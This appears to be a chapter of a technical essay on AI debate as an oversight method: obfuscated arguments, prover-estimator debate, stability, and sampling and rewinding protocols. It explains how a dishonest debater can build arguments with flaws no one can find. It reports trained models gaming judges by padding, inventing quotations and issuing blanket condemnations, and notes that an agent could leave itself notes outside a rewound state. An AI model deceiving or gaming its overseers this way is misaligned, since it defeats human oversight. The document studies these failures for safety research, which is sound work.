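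The debaters chose which subquestion to pursue, because the judge would only have been guessing, and they gave up a small part of their score each time. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can give up points several times, because exposing the mistake wins the debate and earns them back. A dishonest debater who attacks an honest argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

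This rule and others dealt with several kinds of evasion. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater then did not know which subquestion was worth pursuing.

Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate may take more computation than any real debater has. The new observation was that people could create this situation in plain English, using questions about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

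### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano define it, meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to reach a flaw by exploring it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

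The size of the argument matters because random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long one. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The judge would have to check 5,000 steps for an even chance.

The fourth condition separates this from ordinary concealment. Robert Moses knew which phrases in his draft laws gave him power. Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is, so Alice doesn't have to hide anything from him.

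### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater can show that a number is not prime without naming a factor. If an odd number *N* is prime, then 2^(*N* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. For 8,051, the number from the school contest, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves 2,274, so 8,051 can't be prime. This calculation takes about a dozen squarings and doesn't reveal the factors 83 and 97. The same test on RSA-2048 takes about 2,000 squarings, which is trivial for a computer.

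The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime, picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.

Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so suppose both claims cover only candidates up to there. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor in that range, which makes exactly one of the claims false. (Barnes and Christiano don't state this limit. Without it, the honest debater would know which claim to attack first, because the number's two factors lie on either side of the square root.)

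The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. If the honest debater could always tell which claim was false, he could find the factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly asking about an *X* in the middle of the remaining range. Knowing which claim to attack is therefore about as hard as factoring the number. If he guesses, he has less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of choosing the false claim at every step.

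So the honest debater can say only that, because his own argument is right, one of the two claims must be wrong. His opponent can say the same about the honest argument, which also has two parts, a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the primality test reliable. However far the debaters expand either argument, the judge ends up with a step that one side calls certain and the other calls very probably correct. That step is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

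Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would show very little. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest proof. In this case the judge probably could, and Barnes conceded to Filan that the proof wouldn't be very long. The example doesn't show what happens when the honest argument is also long.

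### A recipe for arguments of this kind

Barnes and Christiano give a general method that a dishonest debater can use without cryptography. The debater starts with an answer they have to defend, whether or not it is true. They look for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. It also needs enough content that, if it is false, assuming it anyway would support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then repeats the process.

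Suppose the answer is wrong and the dishonest debater has collected ten independent subclaims, each as likely to be true as false. The chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. On average five are false, which gives the debater plenty of premises for deriving a false answer by valid steps. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can do no better than guess whether any particular subclaim is false.

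A version in formal logic shows how the doubt about each step can shrink. "*P* ⇒ *Q*" means "if *P*, then *Q*" and is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. Let *F* be the false conclusion, and let *A* be a statement that neither debater can settle. Alice claims *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on whether *A* is true.

To defend *A*, she picks another unsettled statement *B* and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, she does the same with a statement *C*. She now has four claims:

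| If in fact | the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

If each statement is independently as likely to be true as false, each of the four claims has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. After twenty rounds of splitting, there are 2²⁰ claims and still only one is false, so any particular claim has a less than one in a million chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't need to know which claim is false, and in a recursive debate she writes out only the claims along the path the debate follows.

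The physics examples are more worrying than the one about icebergs, because (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* is plainly not ordinary reasoning. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published several as trees, in which the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. A commenter noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater's probabilities were exactly what someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

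This evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". Barnes and colleagues had come up with a number of these arguments and concluded from looking at them that somebody with practice could get good at producing them. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is a likely outcome of debate in some settings. That may be right, but a few examples judged informally by the people who wrote them are weak evidence for it.

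### Why an honest argument can look the same

Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, so the judge couldn't simply reject every argument that was long and hard to search. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest trees for comparison, each with around 30 nodes and less than half of the tree expanded. A third, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a judgeable statement in only one branch. Its writer thought the honest side would probably lose if the debate reached node 9, and would then have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

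In the two honest trees, the largest disagreement over any final statement was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Small doubts like this add up. If 30 independent steps each have a 96 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 29 per cent. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without strongly disputing any part of it.

Settling a disagreement of four percentage points is also very hard for a judge. The rules rewarded debaters for the accuracy of their probabilities, using a score related to the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose the honest debater gives a true statement 99.9 per cent and the opponent gives it 96. A judge who believes it with probability *j* expects the honest debater to score better only if

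*j* · ln(0.999 / 0.96) + (1 − *j*) · ln(0.001 / 0.04) > 0,

which requires *j* to be at least 98.9 per cent. A judge who is 97 per cent sure of the true statement would favour the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano report that their judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

Judges' mistakes make random checks even less informative. Suppose an honest argument and an obfuscated one each have 10,000 steps, the obfuscated one contains a single flaw, and the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound steps. In 100 random checks of each argument, the judge will reject on average one step of the honest argument and 1.01 steps of the obfuscated one. It would take a very large number of debates to detect that difference.

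The honest debater can at least describe the situation consistently. Under the rules, a debater's probability for a later claim could depend on the earlier ones, so he could say that the first of two claims has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that the second has a 0 per cent chance if the first is true. The judge then learns that he thinks the claims can't both be right, but not which one is wrong or why to believe him.

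The judge can accept every argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, but that includes obfuscated ones, so premise 5, that false conclusions don't get equally convincing certificates, fails. The judge can instead refuse long arguments unless somebody has checked every step, but that rules out honest ones too. A system might then know that a conclusion is true but have no argument for it that the judge would accept, in which case premise 4 fails.

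### Why recursion stops saving work

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same failure with two oracles. *H* represents human judgement, and *D* represents what the debaters know, including any shortcuts they learned in training. Each oracle answers a question with "yes", "no" or "don't know". *D* gives the same answer as *H* whenever *H* answers "yes" or "no", and it also answers "yes" or "no" to some questions where *H* answers "don't know".

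Suppose that Alice's argument consists of 100 questions to *D*, each of which breaks down into 100 questions that a person can judge. The full argument has 10,000 steps, but a recursive debate seems to need far fewer:

1. Alice writes out the 100 questions with *D*'s answers.
2. Bob names an answer that he says is wrong.
3. Alice breaks that question down into 100 steps that a person can judge.
4. Bob names one of those, and the judge checks it.

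Alice has written 200 steps. With five levels instead of two, she would write 500 where the full argument has 10 billion.

This works if Bob can always find the wrong answer. But *D* might answer "don't know" to all 100 questions in Alice's first list. She can still write "yes" or "no" next to each one and claim that these are *D*'s answers. If exactly one of them is false, Bob cannot tell which. To be sure of finding it, he must have all 100 questions broken down, which takes 10,000 steps and cancels the saving. If there are five levels and Bob guesses at each one, he reaches the false step in one debate out of 10 billion.

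Alice can get into this position with very little work if the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 intervals and writes "no factor" next to each. Exactly one of these answers is false. *D* could easily have answered the original question, but Alice has replaced it with 100 questions that *D* can't answer.

The problem can also arise without two debaters. In comments under their post, Barnes and Christiano expected it to affect iterated amplification, a method in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller questions for copies of a model. If the division produces questions that the model can't answer, the result may be wrong, and an overseer can't always tell a bad division from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

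### The limit to MA

When debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

MA stands for "Merlin–Arthur". Merlin is a powerful prover who sends a single certificate of polynomial length. Arthur is a polynomial-time verifier who can make random choices. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a checking procedure *V* such that, for every question *q*,

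- if the answer is "yes", there is a certificate *x* for which *V*(*q*, *x*) accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if the answer is "no", *V*(*q*, *x*) accepts with probability at most 1/3 for every *x*.

This class is NP with a checker that can toss coins, and many complexity theorists suspect it is no larger than NP. If they are right, it probably leaves out claims that no assignment satisfies a given formula, which perfect debaters could establish.

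A commenter on the post suggested that both debaters first write out a detailed argument in language the judge understands, then quote short passages from each other's text, so that the honest debater could always find a contradiction or an unsupported statement in the dishonest debater's argument. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would run in practice, but is limited to arguments short enough to write down in full. For polynomial-time debaters, that means a certificate of polynomial length.

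The limit is an analogy and hasn't been proved for AI systems. Even if it holds, debate still spares the judge from reading the certificate, because Bob can read all of it and name the flaw, as he does in doubly-efficient debate. The judge's reading can therefore stay short, but the argument can be no longer than the debaters can write and search.

Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that a trained model's internal representations might let it answer questions whose full arguments, in terms people understand, are exponentially long. Debate would then let the model unpack only the disputed parts. They came to think this was too optimistic. The concepts that let a model answer a question quickly may not help it find the flaw in an argument that uses different concepts. They might not make it better at finding errors in any of the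 arguments people can follow. Or the model might be able to find errors in some of those arguments but be unable to convince the judge that it would have found them.

### Attempts to tell the two apart

Barnes and Christiano thought three features of obfuscated arguments were unreliable signs of obfuscation. The first is that the argument isn't the reason anybody came to believe the conclusion. An honest debater often can't present the real reason either, because the judge may lack the concepts or experience behind it. The other two are length and dependence on many steps at once, which their honest argument trees also had.

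An expert might still suspect that an argument is flawed. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A commenter on the 2020 post proposed a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The person who replied called this the obvious next step but expected the honest debater to struggle with it. The debater's reason might be that he has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, which a judge who hasn't solved them can't check.

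*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a more technical test, in which Bob can challenge Alice to solve a problem whose answer he already knows. In the RSA case, he secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks the copy which intervals contain a factor. If it says that none do, Bob reveals the primes and wins. If it admits that it doesn't know, that undermines Alice's claim to know the answers for RSA-2048.

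This works only if Bob can create such planted problems and Alice can't tell them from the real one. A counterexample in the same post uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. Suppose the task is to find an addition to a given text that makes the hash begin with many zeros, as in Bitcoin mining. Bob can't create a problem like this with a known solution unless he does the whole search himself. A small change to the task makes the test available again: if the question also specifies the exact hash, Bob can easily plant a solution by choosing the addition first and computing the hash from it.

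Another commenter asked why Alice couldn't say "I don't know" about Bob's number while claiming to know the answers for the original. According to the reply, Bob would indeed need some guarantee that the two problems were similarly hard, and nobody knew how to state one in a useful form.

A more hopeful suggestion in the same discussion was that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over very many steps, which might be possible only in special circumstances that people could learn to recognise. The reply was that weak versions are common. Whenever somebody asks for the best of something, Alice can offer the best answer she has found while knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Giving Bob extra computing time usually exposes this. Factoring is different because partial effort achieves almost nothing until it finds a factor. The seriousness of the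 problem depends heavily on how often policy or research questions have this all-or-nothing character, which is unknown.

### Do trained debaters do this?

The problem was still open five years later. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need to produce the right training incentives for superhuman systems. A month later, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of choosing one to attack. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. One hope she listed was that such arguments might rarely come up in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct.

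By 2026, researchers were training language models to win debates, which should eventually test that hope. So far the models have mostly learned cruder tricks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems as Alice and criticise the solutions as Bob, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent when Alice trained without an opponent, and it held up better as training continued. But when critiques had no length limit, Bob won nearly every time by being long-winded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

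*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, describes a critic that learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, for instance that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". When the solution was correct, the critic was calling a sound argument flawed without saying where, as the dishonest debater does with the honest proof about RSA-2048. In the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving. Each setting had only one training run. The judge also seems to have been swayed by emotive language, whereas Barnes and Christiano were worried about judges who reason carefully and still can't tell whether an argument is flawed.

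More rounds of debate may help against such tricks. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on coding, puzzles and formal proofs by selecting the outputs that did best with the judge. Where this selection led the models to exploit the judge's weaknesses, adding rounds reduced this exploitation.

These set-ups give obfuscation little chance to appear. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for the critic and the judge to read in full, and the debaters don't split it into subclaims and pursue only one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train models on Brown-Cohen and Irving's recursive protocol, and reported that the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited their opponent's weaknesses. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and a model of that size may fail to learn the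 game at all, let alone learn to obfuscate.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes nearest to the situation that Barnes and Christiano described. Using the correct answers to train Bob, they found that he learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy. Bob would also have improved slowly if he could tell that a solution was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and comparing results under the two rewards isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

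## Arguments robust enough to check by sampling

A debater who can't find the flaw in an argument may still know how likely each part is to be false. If exactly one of 24 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, each has a 1 in 24 chance of being false. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, Bob gives those probabilities instead of naming the flaw. The drawback is that an honest Alice can count on winning only with arguments whose conclusions still hold when there are small errors in their parts.

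### The rounds of a prover-estimator debate

Suppose researchers have run 24 trials of a drug, and 16 found that it works. The question is whether a majority of the trials support the drug, and a 12–12 tie counts as "no". Alice, the prover, says "yes". A person can judge any single trial, so this debate needs only one split into subclaims.

1. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns 1/16 if the draw matches her answer.
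2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then lists subclaims that settle the question, here one for each trial.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which he may link together ("exactly one of these is false"). The protocol draws a full set of answers from them and works out what these imply for the main question. If Alice said "too low", she earns ¼ × (implied answer − Bob's earlier probability), where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that.
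4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. A person judges the subclaim. Alice earns the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability if she got the direction right, and loses it if she didn't.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In a longer debate, the subclaim Alice picks becomes the next main question, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the debate reaches something a person can judge. The available reward grows by a constant factor each round, which is 4 in this example.

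In earlier recursive debates Bob chose which subclaim to pursue, but here Alice chooses because she has to show that one of Bob's numbers is wrong. In the last round, a copy of Alice supplies the evidence the person reads. The copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

The rewards make lying expensive for Bob. This is what an honest Alice earns against three versions of him:

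| | Bob is honest | Bob says 0%, then admits what the trials found | Bob says 0% and keeps lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last column, Bob has to deny at least four of the 16 favourable trials to keep his story consistent. He denies four at random to spread the lie as thinly as he can, which gives each favourable trial a probability of 75 per cent. Alice picks one, the person confirms that it was favourable, and she earns 1 − ¾. Bob would have lost only 1/16 by telling the truth. The rewards grow so that Alice's gain when she catches him outweighs anything she lost earlier.

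### One false subclaim among 24

Now suppose Alice is the dishonest one and argues, as before, that RSA-2048 is prime because none of her intervals contains a factor. This time there are 24 intervals.

Bob can run a primality test, so he gives her main claim a probability of 0 and she earns nothing in step 1. He then says that exactly one of the 24 subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That is consistent with his first answer, so she earns nothing in step 3 either.

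She now has to pick an interval. Suppose for simplicity that a checker can settle it. If she says that Bob's 23/24 is too low, she gains 1/24 in 23 cases out of 24 and loses 23/24 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". She could do better only if she had some idea of where the factor was. If she splits an interval into 24 smaller ones, Bob's probability for a true subclaim is off by only about 1/576.

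Most obfuscated arguments won't be this symmetrical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues need to show that Bob can always find suitable probabilities. They start by having Bob treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Then they look for a test, built from Alice's abilities, that gives different results on average for Bob's answers and the true ones. They shift his probabilities to shrink the difference, then look for another test. After a number of corrections proportional to 2^*q*/δ², where *q* is the number of subclaims, no such test gives a difference of δ or more, so Alice can't reliably find an estimate to attack.

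Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves that a good enough Bob exists and puts an upper limit on the computation he needs, but training still has to find him.

### Stability

An honest Alice is safe against a lying Bob in the drug debate because he can't change the majority without being noticeably wrong about individual trials. Stability makes this precise. Let *z* be the list of true answers to the subclaims and *M*(*z*) the conclusion they imply. Replace *z* with a random list *z*′ in which each answer, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such *z*′,

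Pr[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρ · ε.

Bob's most efficient lie about the drug made each favourable trial wrong with probability 4/16 = 1/4 and was certain to change the conclusion, so ρ = 4. The paper describes the example in proportions. If two-thirds of the studies favour the drug, a sixth of all studies would have to turn out flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 whether there are 24 studies or 24,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or legal argument.

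Software tests are their other example. A reviewer may find it hard to spot a bug in a large change to a program, but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. No single test proves much, but the programmer can supply enough of them that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one. This works for the claim that the code usually does what it should, but less well for the claim that it has no security hole, because an attacker needs only one untested input.

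The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which left a mistake in the main theorem. The definition limited errors in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits errors in marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project, found and fixed the error.

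The difference matters because Bob can make his lies depend on each other. Suppose he says that exactly one of 24 true subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each of his marginal probabilities is then off by only 1/24. But given that the first 23 are true, his claim implies that the last is certainly false, when it is actually true. A definition that covers only small conditional errors leaves out this kind of lie.

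### What the corrected theorems guarantee

The theorems cover yes-or-no questions where either answer, if correct, would have a proof that a checker could verify with the help of human judgements. Let *q* be the number of subclaims in each split and *d* the number of levels of splitting.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
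- Soundness: for every Alice there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most Pr[Alice is right]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. This holds even when her arguments are unstable and neither debater can answer the subclaims.
- Cost: this Bob is a circuit of size *O*(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²) that can consult Alice at every gate, where *n* is the length of the question.

Here η is a margin of error that the designers choose. A smaller margin requires a larger Bob.

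Only the completeness guarantee assumes stability. If stability fails, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but Bob can still defeat a false one. Leike was also willing to reject some true conclusions in order to rule out false ones.

Both guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate. They show that Alice earns most by answering correctly, so developers could use the debates for training. Developers can also tell whether training has worked. If Alice's average earnings stay below the level set by the completeness guarantee, she is either giving wrong answers or relying on arguments that don't meet the conditions.

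Another theorem describes the equilibria that training should reach. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, which in practice would mean updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. At any such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that both conditions hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of them. For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, the conditions may each fail on only about one question in 410,000. This requirement is sufficient but may not be necessary, so real training might tolerate more failures, but it is hard to meet for arguments about messy subjects.

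The bound on Bob's size is also enormous. It includes the factor 2^(3*q*) because he gives a probability for every combination of answers, and for 24 subclaims that factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem treats *q* as a small constant and describes how the required computation grows, so it doesn't show that anyone could run such a debate in practice.

### Why a chain of necessary steps saves nothing

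A purely conjunctive argument, whose conclusion holds only if all *q* of its subclaims are true, has ρ = *q*. Suppose that all of Alice's subclaims are true, and Bob says that one of them, chosen at random, is false. Each answer is then wrong with probability 1/*q*, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is at least *q*. It can't be higher, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances.

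If the designers ignore this, Bob can gain by lying at an honest Alice's expense. Suppose the rewards are still those for ρ = 4, and Alice correctly claims that all 24 trials were properly run. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0, then says that exactly one trial was badly run, so each of his estimates is 23/24. Alice earns 1/24 in the last step, less than the 1/16 she would have earned against an honest Bob.

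Setting ρ to 24 removes his incentive, but training then needs about as many debates as the full argument has steps. When Bob guesses which subclaim to attack, a recursive debate exposes a single hidden flaw about once in *q*^*d* debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of debates needed for a useful training signal to about ρ^*d*. With *q* = 24 subclaims at each of *d* = 5 levels, the full argument has 24⁵ steps, or about 8 million. A decomposition with ρ = 4 needs on the order of 4⁵ debates, which is 1,024, while one with ρ = 24 needs about 8 million.

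The bound on Bob's computation is no better. η is useful only if it is smaller than the reward it is measured against, 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so the factor 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ^(2*d*+2). For a conjunctive argument, ρ^(2*d*+2) equals *q*^(2*d*+2), which is more than the square of the number of steps. In general, the bound grows more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than *q*, so when ρ is 4, each claim must be split into at least 17 subclaims.

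This rules out the most obvious way to use the protocol, which is to split the claim "this computation is correct" into "the first half is correct" and "the second half is correct", then keep halving. Every split is an "and" of two parts, so *q* = ρ = 2. A computation of 2²⁰ steps has twenty levels, so ρ^*d* is again 2²⁰. The prover has to find a different argument for the conclusion, with more evidence than the conclusion needs.

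### Sampling with a single prover

If a conclusion has more supporting evidence than it requires, the checker may not need an opponent. Chen and colleagues proposed sampling the work of a single prover instead.

This can't work efficiently when a single wrong answer reverses the conclusion, as with the question of whether a million judgements include an even number of yeses. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their protocols have this outline:

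1. Alice commits herself to a complete list of the judgements and their answers.
2. She proves that the conclusion follows from the list.
3. The checker picks entries at random and asks people whether the answers are right.

The second step involves no human judgement, because the list supplies all the answers, so ordinary interactive proofs can handle it.

If Alice's conclusion is false but does follow from her list, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong. The probability that *t* random samples all miss the wrong entries is at most

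(1 − ε)^*t* ≤ e^(−ε*t*),

which falls to 1/6 when *t* = (ln 6)/ε, or about 1.8/ε. Suppose that there are 24,000 drug trials and 16,000 are favourable. Someone who wants to deny the majority has to misreport at least 4,000 of them, a sixth of the total. Eleven samples miss all of these less than one time in six, and a hundred samples miss them about once in 80 million. These numbers would be the same for 24 million trials.

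Robustness is stricter than stability. For a single split into subclaims, an ε-robust conclusion is always ρ-stable with ρ no larger than about 1/ε. In the drug example, 1/ε is 6 and ρ is 4. But a stable conclusion may not be robust. If a conclusion depends entirely on one judgement in a list of a thousand, its ρ is 1, the best possible value. Bob can't be wrong about the conclusion without being equally wrong about that judgement, and Alice knows to send the person there. But one wrong answer in a thousand is enough to change the conclusion, and a checker who samples at random will probably miss it.

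The first step of the outline is harder than it looks, because a dishonest Alice would want to correct an entry once she knows the checker has picked it. One version of the protocol has her send a cryptographic fingerprint of the list in advance. It needs about 2/ε human judgements, but it is secure only against provers who can't break the cryptography. Another version avoids cryptography, but the checker's running time depends on the size and depth of the computation. The number of judgements grows when later questions depend on earlier answers, and is roughly ten times as large with ten layers of dependent questions.

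### Rewinding the prover

An overseer who runs the AI system on its own machines has another way to stop Alice from changing her answers. The overseer can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. Guan and colleagues call protocols that use this ability "rewindable interactive proofs".

Alice first works out an encoded version of her list and of the computation based on it, but she doesn't send this text, which may be very long. To read a position in it, the checker returns Alice to the moment she finished the text and asks for that position alone. She can't remember the checker's other questions, so her answer can't depend on them, just as if she had written everything down and handed it over. Cross-examination relies on the same lack of memory, but it also needs a second debater who knows which questions to ask.

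The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the original computation. The checker has to read a description of the computation once and can then check its result on many inputs. Each check takes about 1/ε human judgements and time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε.

The protocol needs no cryptography, which is an advantage when the prover is an AI system. A system capable enough to need this kind of oversight might also be able to break the assumptions that cryptography relies on. Guan and colleagues point to AI-discovered results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. They also found that replacing the cryptography in Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations, with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

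The guarantee fails if Alice can keep notes anywhere the checker doesn't rewind. A language model that only produces text is easy to rewind, but an agent with internet access could leave itself a message on an outside server. The checker would then have to cut off that access during the proof or rewind everything the agent can write to.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In place of a human judge, they used a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation to be checked runs the classifier on many random six-pixel samples of one image and outputs whether more than half of the predictions are a particular digit, such as 5.

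The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. At every size, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, with medians between 74 and 80. The number of queries stayed nearly constant because the robustness of the majority hardly changed, with a median between 0.30 and 0.32. If 31 per cent of a list has to be wrong, 76 random samples will miss every wrong entry less than once in a trillion attempts.

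The checker needed more views to save time than to save queries. It became faster than running the whole computation at about 7 million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation itself. This comparison understates the time the protocol could save, because the classifier's answers were looked up in a table, which took almost no time. If every query took a minute of a person's time, the checker would be faster at all but the smallest numbers of views.

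The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and list fairly serious limitations. They chose 50 images for which the majority was already robust, so the results don't show that it is robust for images in general, let alone for harder tasks. The views were random, whereas a debater would pick misleading ones. The checker also didn't need a prover, because it could have estimated a simple majority by sampling about as many views directly. The protocol is useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next, and this one did neither. The experiment confirms what the formula already implied, that the number of queries depends on robustness instead of size.

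### True conclusions that the protocols reject

Chen and colleagues think that many natural tasks are robust or can be made so. They argue that because people make mistakes, a conclusion that changes whenever a few human answers change isn't very meaningful. But their first example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one of 200 passages is bad, the answer is "no", and a checker who samples eleven passages has a 5.5 per cent chance of finding it. The checker could instead ask whether at least 90 per cent of the passages are acceptable. That question is robust when the true share is well above or below 90 per cent, but a contract with one ruinous clause would pass.

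They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes, but it doesn't make a chain of necessary steps robust. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and nine people judge each one. Someone who wants to change the verdict on a single step has to misreport five of the 900 answers, or about 0.6 per cent. With one person per step, they would have to misreport one answer in 100, or 1 per cent. The checker would have to sample several hundred of the 900 answers, whereas one person could have checked all 100 steps.

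The single-prover protocols also assume that the checker has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do at all as an open problem. An overseer who lacks the system's concepts usually faces tasks of this kind.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can reject true conclusions. Alice may be able to break a question into subclaims that she can answer, but only in unstable ways. The protocol then rejects her true conclusion because it can't distinguish her argument from a false one with the same structure. She needs only one stable decomposition, and training would reward her for finding it, but one may not exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions involve either mathematical claims, for which debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check, or claims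 based on noisy evidence, which are stable. An argument that combines the two, such as a long engineering derivation from measured quantities, might not fit into either group.

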